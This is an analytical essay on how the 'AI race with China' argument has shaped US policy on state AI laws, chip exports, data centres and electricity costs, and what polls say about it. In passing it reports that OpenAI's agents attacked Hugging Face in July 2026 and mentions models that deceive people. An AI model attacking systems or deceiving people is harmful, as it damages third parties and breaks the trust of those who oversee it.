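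In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress to follow on AI regulation. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that 50 different sets of rules threatened to "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). But the administration wanted Congress to leave local authorities free to decide where data centres go, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports. People who want to build first think local refusals are among the main ways America could lose the race. The race argument alone can't explain why the administration would override a state's safety law but respect a county's zoning decision. The probable reason is that data centres were unpopular in an election year.

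Colorado is the clearest case of a state giving way. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, but no court had ruled. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law the day he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once, so Colorado might have weakened it even without federal pressure.

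In June two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

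Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and that Obernolte has not yet signed on. After eighteen months of attempts, no federal statute overrides state AI laws.

Technology companies have a case for a single national rule that doesn't depend on competition with China. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal data they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objected to the proposed freeze because "three years is a lifetime in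 AI". *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) says that large technology firms have complained about a "patchwork" ever since Californians passed a privacy law in 2020. The firms wanted one national rule before most people had heard of an AI race, though the race may have helped them find allies.

### The safety order of May 2026

President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony on 21 May 2026, telling reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The order followed the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft, most of which concerned the government's own computer defences. The draft also proposed a voluntary scheme under which developers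 could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The drafters had expressly ruled out any compulsory licence.

Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called Trump that morning. He reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) reports that officials had thought Sacks supported the order until the night before.

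There are several other explanations for the cancellation. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), one source says Trump "just hates regulation", and another questions why the Treasury should take a leading role in fixing software flaws. People cited in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't attend the signing. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both spoke to Trump shortly before he cancelled, though Musk denied having killed the order. The industry was divided. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the review scheme.

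Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, twelve days late. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only one other notable change, a consulting role for the commerce secretary. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called it "practically the same document". The race argument, along with any other factors, had led only to the short delay and a shorter review.

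Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but took the objections to a 90-day review seriously. A company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't, and the government's testing centre might not have enough staff, since developers had recently released six models in three months. The doubt about staff seems stronger than the worry about falling behind China, because a review delays a model's release but not the training of its successor. They themselves feared that the government would have no settled procedure when a serious AI attack came, and would write harsh rules in a panic.

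### Chips: refuse them or sell them

The Biden administration applied the race argument when it restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The reasoning was that the best AI needs the best chips, and that American and allied companies controlled the chip designs and manufacturing machines, which China could not quickly replace. Refusing to sell would therefore slow China more than it slowed the United States.

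Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) adds two causes. Shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic had made officials worry about supply chains in general. After his social programme collapsed in Congress, Biden also found that rivalry with China could win support for expensive industrial policy. The export controls reduced Nvidia's sales, so the company's money can't explain them.

Trump began in much the same way. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with Biden's limits. By summer he had changed his mind, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him, arguing that America gains if China depends on American chips. On this reasoning, Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei more money for research and leads programmers to write software for its chips. The commerce secretary,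 Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep". They thought the chips would directly strengthen China's AI, and that this mattered more than which company its developers bought from. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Nvidia stood to gain, and so did the Treasury, because Trump demanded a quarter of the revenue. He was also trying to preserve a trade truce with Beijing, which had threatened to restrict exports of rare earths that American manufacturers need.

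So far the change has affected licences more than China's computing power. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped. Chinese officials took offence at Lutnick's remark and told developers not to buy the H20, and Beijing later told companies to hold off on the H200 as well. This is a serious problem for Lutnick's reasoning, because a government set on independence from American chips will not let its companies become addicted to them.

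The case for refusing to export chips to China also has a weakness, which Phenomenal World describes as a dilemma: if DeepSeek built R1 without banned chips, China doesn't need them, and if it used smuggled ones, the controls don't work. But the controls might also have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it, which is all many of their supporters expected.

Policy has recently moved back towards restricting chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both want chip restrictions in this year's defence bill. Again, there is another explanation, which is that Huang had just admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

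### Permits, federal land and New York's refusal

Biden and Trump both used the fear of falling behind to justify opening federal land to data centres. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden told the defence and energy departments each to find at least three sites that companies could lease, and said he would not let America be out-built. Developers would have to pay their own costs and supply enough clean power to match their use.

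Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025, the day he published his AI Action Plan, and replaced it with his own. He told agencies to offer suitable land, look for exemptions from environmental review and speed up permits for large projects, such as those that need more than 100 megawatts. The order also covers equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, but does not mention wind or solar. That same month, his Interior Department made wind and solar projects on federal land harder to approve. If speed had been the government's only concern, it would probably have welcomed solar farms, which can often be built faster than any other power source. The race argument helps to explain why both presidents offered the land, but the differences between their parties are a much better explanation for the terms.

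Federal orders have limited effect because most data centres stand on private land and need state or local permits. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the country's first statewide moratorium on permits for new large data centres. Regulators have up to a year to write stronger rules on electricity costs and the environment. Jeannie Salo, writing for the Atlantic Council, called the moratorium the most consequential policy response yet to the backlash and warned that the country could lose the AI race in the political arena. About a dozen other states were considering similar measures.

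Hochul was running for re-election while voters worried about their electricity bills, so she had a strong reason to act even if she accepted everything Salo said about China. She could also easily discount the harm to the national lead, since a developer could build in Pennsylvania instead. Salo's best reply is that if a dozen states all rely on their neighbours to build data centres, too few may do so.

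The 75 projects delayed or cancelled early in 2026, which Salo also cites, come from a count by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition. Their total value, over $130 billion, is weak evidence that the argument has failed, because it combines projects that may still go ahead with projects that won't. In the group's first count, published in 2025, delayed projects accounted for $46 billion and blocked ones for $18 billion. Developers also drop projects because they can't get power or financing, and some propose several sites when they need only one. The count also doesn't record how often anyone used the race argument. Where people did use it, it didn't prevent the delays or cancellations, but residents may have objected to the noise or water use without thinking much about competition with China.

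### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind many of these decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice": win first and write the safety rules later. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he doesn't argue about whether there is a race. He asks whether deregulating would help a country win one, and concludes that three things would have to be true:

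1. Extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

Abiri answers the first with Stanford figures on how fast American leads have faded. In Arena's chatbot rankings, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps shrank even though American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Abiri's explanation is that researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years.

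The test scores make the convergence look more complete than it was. Two models that answer nearly every question on an old test get similar scores, even if one is much better at harder work. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023. A short lead that American companies keep renewing may still be valuable, for instance if they can find software flaws before a rival does. Abiri grants that the sacrifice might be rational if being a year ahead were decisive. His figures also measure only capability, so they don't rule out the lasting lead in customers that some people expect.

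He challenges the second assumption by pointing out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months for its security assessment. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median review time at the American drug regulator fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and other reforms.

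The British and American examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but they don't compare either with no regulation. The ERNIE Bot example is awkward for both sides because it shows that Chinese developers do face rules, but also that a rule can delay them by six months, nearly as long as the American lead. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His more modest claim, that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does, is much easier to defend.

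Most of the article concerns the third assumption. Abiri argues that deregulation removes the tools against each danger as it arrives: labels that show where an image came from, checks on models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and later, controls on AGI. He also answers three arguments for going first:

- **Democracies should reach AGI first and build in their values.** He replies that a rival can steal or copy the model and strip out its safeguards. One of his examples is wrong, since Meta released Llama 3 deliberately. It was the original LLaMA that leaked, in 2023.
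- **Safety researchers need the most advanced models to study.** They already have access to models that deceive people, he says, and still can't fix them. Rules need not stop research either. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, agreed on containment rules and carried on for decades without a reported incident.
- **Early leads compound, while rivals get safety discoveries for free.** He replies that early rules bring advantages of their own, because shared standards attract talent and investment.

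The best answer to Abiri is that American rules mostly bind American developers. A propagandist or terrorist could download a Chinese open-weight model instead, so the rules might improve safety less than he suggests while American companies bear the cost. This objection is strong where the danger is misuse and a Chinese model of similar ability is only months away, but it is much weaker for accidents, which are most likely to involve the most capable systems first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and stricter American rules could have applied to them.

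### Telling the argument's influence from money and party

The most useful evidence comes from decisions where the argument conflicts with a company's financial interests. The 2022 chip controls were one such decision, and the argument seems to have prevailed. In the H200 decision, both sides invoked the race, so the argument can't explain the outcome. The trade talks and Huang's access to Trump are more likely reasons.

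Drafts also help show what the argument changed. The May 2026 order is unusual because the public can compare versions from before and after Sacks's call. Emails and call records would show whether officials changed other texts for the same reason. Some of these records may come out next year, since Democrats have promised to investigate the chip decisions and the industry's ties to the White House.

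Researchers could also compare how a legislator treats two bills that the industry wants equally, when only one has an obvious link to China. For example, a national privacy law that overrides state laws would compare well with an AI law that does the same. If legislators of the same party who received similar donations supported the AI bill more strongly, the race argument might account for the difference. A cleaner test would be to send legislators' staff summaries of a bill that differ only in the reason given for it, with some citing China and others compliance costs. However, what staff say in a survey may not predict how a legislator votes.

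From January, the new Congress will hear the same warnings about China as the last one did, and its votes will test how much the argument influences policy. If the House passes Trahan's version and leaves stricter state laws in place, the change of party will have mattered more than the argument. A vote to ban sales of the best chips to China over Nvidia's objections would be hard to attribute to the company's money, although the scandal over Huang has given members another reason to support a ban.

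## Whether the argument persuades the public

Surveys find that most Americans consider U.S. leadership in AI important and that most oppose new data centres in their area. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey that spring in which 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". About 72% answered 6 or more, and 37% chose 10. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed that summer opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, which accounts for the whole increase.

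If both figures held at the same time, at least a third of Americans would want the lead and object to the data centre (72 + 61 − 100 = 33). These views are consistent, because people can value a goal but reject a particular burden that comes with it, or accept the burden in principle but doubt that a given project serves the goal. RAND's question didn't present leadership as a tradeoff, so the answers show only that people value it. They don't support RAND's further conclusion that Americans think winning the race should be a top national priority, because someone who gave AI leadership a 10 might have given cheap electricity a 10 as well.

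Many Americans also seem to doubt that more AI will help against China. Annenberg asked whether AI would have a good or bad effect on 13 areas of life, including American competition with China. For that area, the share who expected a bad effect was 38 percentage points larger than the share who expected a good one. Some who expected a bad effect may have meant only that AI would make the rivalry more bitter. Heavy AI users were far less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% against 64%).

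Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% called American leadership in developing AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. A speaker can therefore claim either 43% or 77% support for leading, depending on whether the middle group is counted. The groups most receptive to the argument still mostly oppose a local data centre. People over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to call leadership extremely or very important (56% against 26%), but 57% of the over-65s in Annenberg's survey opposed a data centre in their area. Among Republicans, 54% considered leadership extremely or very important in Pew's survey, and 54% opposed a local data centre in Annenberg's.

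Pew also asked who was ahead. Only 12% said the United States and 36% said China, although Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead but less likely to consider leadership very important, so believing that the country has fallen behind apparently doesn't, by itself, make people want to catch up.

### Polls that name a price

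In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh AI safety against staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but even on those terms more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when the stated risk was that American companies might become less competitive. A majority in that earlier survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so these voters care about China but care more about safety. The word "might" probably made the choice easier, because a voter could pick strict rules and still hope to keep the lead.

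A 2025 poll commissioned by supporters of the race argument gave an even more lopsided result. Gallup conducted it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Eric Schmidt founded after he chaired the national AI commission. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules. The wording helps to explain the margin, because the question didn't mention China and few people like to say they want less data security.

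Sponsors on the other side have also worded questions to suit themselves. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates caution, asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the first. But that option included a promise to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people worried about national security also had a good reason to choose it. In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned another poll. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that guardrails had more support than the view that America should lead China in technology. The poll seems to compare support for two separate opinions,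 which doesn't tell us which people would choose if they could have only one.

In June 2026 The Center Square, a news service, ran the poll that most directly addressed the dispute over data centres. It asked whether more data centres were important for national security and competing with China, or not worth the potential strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure. According to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), 54% said they weren't worth it, 29% chose national security and competing with China, and 17% were unsure. Power 107's *Poll* reports that Trump voters sided against data centres by 44% to 41% and Harris voters by 63% to 19%. The question mentioned local drawbacks but no local benefits, such as jobs or tax revenue, which may have reduced support for data centres.

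Support for moving quickly on AI was 9% in Gallup's poll, which didn't mention China, and 29% in The Center Square's, which did. The questions also differed in other ways, so the mention of China may not explain the whole gap. A sizeable minority appears to accept the race argument, and Trump voters are almost evenly split on it.

### What messages change

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a similar result when it asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. That is a large shift for one argument, but participants had just heard only one side, and some may have given the answer they thought the pollsters wanted.

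Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by giving different people different messages at random. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an experiment of this kind in 2019. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A comparison group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

- The first quoted a National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
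- The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The third gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

The participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

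According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the article about staying ahead had little effect on people's views. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Since the Hawking article gave the same warning without the same effect, the result may be partly due to Musk himself or to chance. The article about staying ahead also had less room to shift opinion, because even the comparison group had read about an arms race. People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). This fits the later polls, in which people want both the lead and the rules unless they have to choose between them.

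Short messages can change views on AI policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Those who read about AI's environmental benefits became more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. The experiment did not test whether fear of China makes people accept a data centre nearby.

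The nearest evidence on whether the fear of falling behind persuades the public comes from the Rainey Center, a policy group that tests arguments in favour of data centres. In July 2026 it showed 1,017 registered voters nine such arguments in pairs and asked which was better. Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) reports that the jobs argument won 65% of its pairings, while the three national security arguments ranked lowest. One of these, about China and data storage, lost more often than it won in every group, including Republicans. But an argument that loses to jobs can still persuade some people. In an earlier test, voters considered eight arguments separately, and the Rainey Center concluded that the China argument "still carries real weight" but less than taxes, jobs or inflation. In the same research, learning that a project would pay for grid upgrades made 42% of voters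 more supportive.

The conditions placed on a data centre may matter more to the public than the arguments for building it. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters about a data centre in their community. With no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, opposition fell to 38% and support rose to 47%. Asked to compare the two, voters preferred the regulated data centre by 74% to 6%. The institute also says that more than 70% of each party would accept one built with guardrails, but that figure must refer to the comparison, since only 47% of voters said they would allow it.

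The institute campaigns for such rules, so its wording deserves some suspicion. "Guardrails" sounds reassuring, and the voters didn't have to consider what the rules would cost or whether anyone would enforce them. The size of the change is still surprising, because rules on AI models do nothing about noise or water. Part of the opposition to data centres may therefore be opposition to AI. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling by the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, which also suggests that people worry less about power bills than about how a data centre would affect life in their community.

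### The ballots of November 2026

On 3 November people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted slightly more measures but found the same pattern. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) puts the overall vote against data centres at 77%. Opponents say the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

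These votes are better evidence than polls in one respect, because they had consequences. But they took place where people already objected. More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and nearly half were in Ohio. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. Across Ohio, 55% of adults opposed a data centre in their community, according to a university poll in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). This rough comparison suggests that the local results overstate general opposition by around 20 points, though a majority would still be opposed.

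Headlines about towns "banning" data centres were often wrong. Many of the measures cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or last for a limited period such as 180 days. A supporter of such a cap might be happy with a small data centre. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes one of the strictest measures, a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In the industry's one victory, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects, which doesn't show that they would welcome a data centre.

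None of the reported ballot measures asked voters about China. Voters had plenty of chances to hear the race argument from President Trump and his officials, so it clearly wasn't enough to win in these places, though it may have narrowed the margins. The votes have probably had little practical effect on the race so far, because state law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027.

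### Whether China is behind the opposition

Some supporters of building first think the public would be friendlier if China weren't interfering. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The claim that China runs fake accounts to attack data centres is separate from the claim that it pays American activists.

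There is good evidence for the fake accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably employees of a private Chinese company that works for provincial governments. They asked in Chinese for English comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted this material on X with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts and no sign that they had spread beyond the operation. This finding is more believable because OpenAI would have benefited from the opposite one.

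In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which roughly 200 had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* quotes his conclusion that "no real humans saw these posts". He also thinks OpenAI and X found the same operation, so their announcements shouldn't count as separate findings. Local opposition rose by 12 points after March, when these accounts had been silent for weeks, which is another problem for the theory that they fuelled the backlash.

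Renée DiResta, who used to study foreign influence operations at Stanford, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Six Chinese and Iranian networks posted about 706,000 tweets around the 2022 midterm elections, and 84% of the tweets got no likes. She still thinks platforms should remove such networks, but she wants outsiders to be able to check what the accounts did.

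Industry groups have also collected posts against data centres from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, but they admit that they can't say how many come from China or its proxies, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. One example is "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that operates from Bangladesh. The analytics company Graphika thinks such pages may exist just to make money. In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika says that Americans lead the online conversation. WIRED also cites a survey of 15 countries in which support for data centres was lowest in the United States. This could be because China has successfully targeted Americans, or because people dislike data centres more where companies are building so many.

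The evidence that China pays activists is weaker. Most accusers rely on a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly promotes cryptocurrency. It says that foreign-tied charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups, but the donors it names there are Swiss and British. The more relevant allegation is about Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, told a House subcommittee in September that Singham's network had been active in 21 campaigns in 14 states. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* reports his claim that these campaigns had contributed to delays or cuts affecting $23.6 billion of investment. But a group can take part in a campaign without causing its success, and several of the groups named in the report denied having Chinese money. Even if Lyman's figure is right, it is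 less than a fifth of the roughly $130 billion in projects that, by Data Center Watch's count, opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026 alone.

The Alliance for a Better Utah, one of Kevin O'Leary's targets in the Stratos dispute in Utah, said he had claimed that it received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. O'Leary has published nothing to support the claim. The group's tax documents for 2024 show revenue of about $200,000, in line with the previous decade, though they don't cover 2026, when the dispute began.

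Some of the people most worried about Chinese influence concede that the opposition is largely real. Senator Tom Cotton, who asked the Justice Department to investigate, wrote that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs. Lyman told Congress that a foreign campaign and genuine worries could coexist. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, accepted that China was trying to influence the debate, but said he had frozen construction because of what Texans told him. New York's Democratic governor had already signed a moratorium.

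Chinese state media openly take part in the dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* accuses CGTN, China Daily and the Global Times of aggressive campaigns that blame American data centres for high prices and strain on the grid. American newspapers have run many stories on the same subjects. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) reports that Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, thinks state media are "riding that wave". Linvill finds them more eager to praise China's own data centres.

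Global Times' *Bringing China into America's data center debate misses real US challenge* responds to Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, who had warned against banning data centres and letting China win. The article relies on American evidence, including a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed data centres in their area, and argues that talk of China distracts from problems Americans need to solve at home. It also suggests that Washington reconsider its restrictions on imports of clean-energy equipment. Easing them would benefit China, which makes most of the world's solar panels.

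## Who pays for the power supply, and for how long

Opponents of data centres often say the centres raise everyone's electricity bills. Vance Ginn, who wants the United States to build first, thinks large users should cover the costs they create. Whether they do depends partly on how regulators divide a utility's costs and partly on how long they stay.

### How a utility recovers its costs

In much of the United States, one utility has a monopoly on supplying electricity to an area, and a state commission sets its prices. The commission adds up the utility's running costs, the part of each plant's and line's cost charged to customers that year, and a return on the part they have not yet repaid. It divides the total among groups such as households, shops and factories, mostly according to how much electricity they use and when. It then sets prices that should bring in each group's share.

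Dividing the total is a matter of judgement. The utility proposes a split, other groups argue for theirs, and large data centre companies can afford to hire experts in cost allocation, as the University of Florida notes. Utilities also make private deals. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes a lawsuit that revealed Duke Energy had offered a large customer a discount because it planned to recover the $325 million from its other customers. It quotes the researcher Eliza Martin, who thinks utilities are probably now doing the same for data centres.

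A commission usually lets a utility recover any spending that was prudent given what it knew at the time. If the demand later disappears, customers generally keep paying for the plant. Households could still be paying in the 2060s for a plant that a commission approved because of what China might do by 2028. Building in a hurry makes it more likely that a plant won't be needed, because the utility has to order equipment before it knows which data centres will open, and some developers ask several utilities to supply the same project. A utility also earns its return on what it builds, so it has little reason to question a high forecast.

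### A 40-year plant and a 10-year customer

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant that should last 40 years, to supply a data centre with a 10-year contract. Ignoring interest, the plant costs $25 million a year, so the contract covers $250 million. If the customer then leaves and no one replaces it, the remaining $750 million falls on the utility's million households, or $750 each. Other terms change the result:

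| Contract | Customer pays | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, full cost | $250 million | $750 |
| 20 years, full cost | $500 million | $500 |
| 10 years, pays by use, uses half | $125 million | $875 |
| The same, with an 80% minimum payment | $200 million | $800 |
| 10 years, full cost, $400 million exit fee | $650 million | $350 |

A minimum payment protects households from a customer that stays but uses less power than it promised. It doesn't cover the 30 years after the contract ends, so households also need a longer contract or an exit fee. An exit fee protects them only if the company that owes it can pay. Developers often set up a separate company for each site, so a careful utility also asks for a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company.

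If the utility earns 7% a year on whatever customers still owe, interest adds about $810 to each household's bill over the 30 years, more than doubling it. But the plant can still produce electricity, and if a new customer takes half the output, each household's share of the original cost falls to $375. A single departure might therefore do little damage in a region short of power. A general fall in demand for AI would be more dangerous, because many utilities would be looking for new customers at once.

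### How forecasts raise prices in PJM

Bills can also rise before anyone builds anything. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds capacity auctions, in which the owners of power stations offer to be available in a future year. PJM forecasts demand to decide how much capacity to buy, and pays every successful bidder the same price.

A small rise in the forecast can therefore be very expensive. Suppose PJM buys 100 units at $100 each, for $10,000. If the forecast rises to 105 units and the price to $130, the total becomes $13,650. Of the $3,650 increase, $650 pays for the five extra units and $3,000 goes to power stations that would have been available anyway.

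PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has estimated how much of this is due to data centres by working out what the auctions would have cost without their demand. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, over the last four auctions. In the first half of 2026, the effect was $11.11 per megawatt-hour, about a tenth of the total wholesale cost. If suppliers passed all of it on, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more.

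NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) describes the $29 billion as a cost over roughly the past two years, but customers have yet to pay much of it because the auctions cover power up to May 2029. PJM (2026) points out that some suppliers have their own power stations or long-term contracts, which shield them from the auction price. Data centres' effect on capacity costs explains less than a third of the $38 rise in PJM's wholesale cost between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. However, the monitor left out any effect on energy and transmission costs, so the full effect of data centres is probably larger.

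Much of the money is for data centres that don't exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of this was for unbuilt ones. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* therefore blames the design of such markets rather than data centres, noting that some other regions pay generators only for the electricity they deliver. The monitor wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026) reports that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM in November to postpone the next auction until PJM had taken data centres out of the forecast.

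High prices are supposed to attract new power stations, which would eventually bring prices down. This is hardly working in PJM, which paid the maximum price in July and still ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard. Without the price cap, the auction would have cost $29.7 billion. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame obstacles outside the market for the slow arrival of new supply. While those obstacles remain, higher prices mostly reward the owners of existing power stations.

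### Texas without a capacity auction

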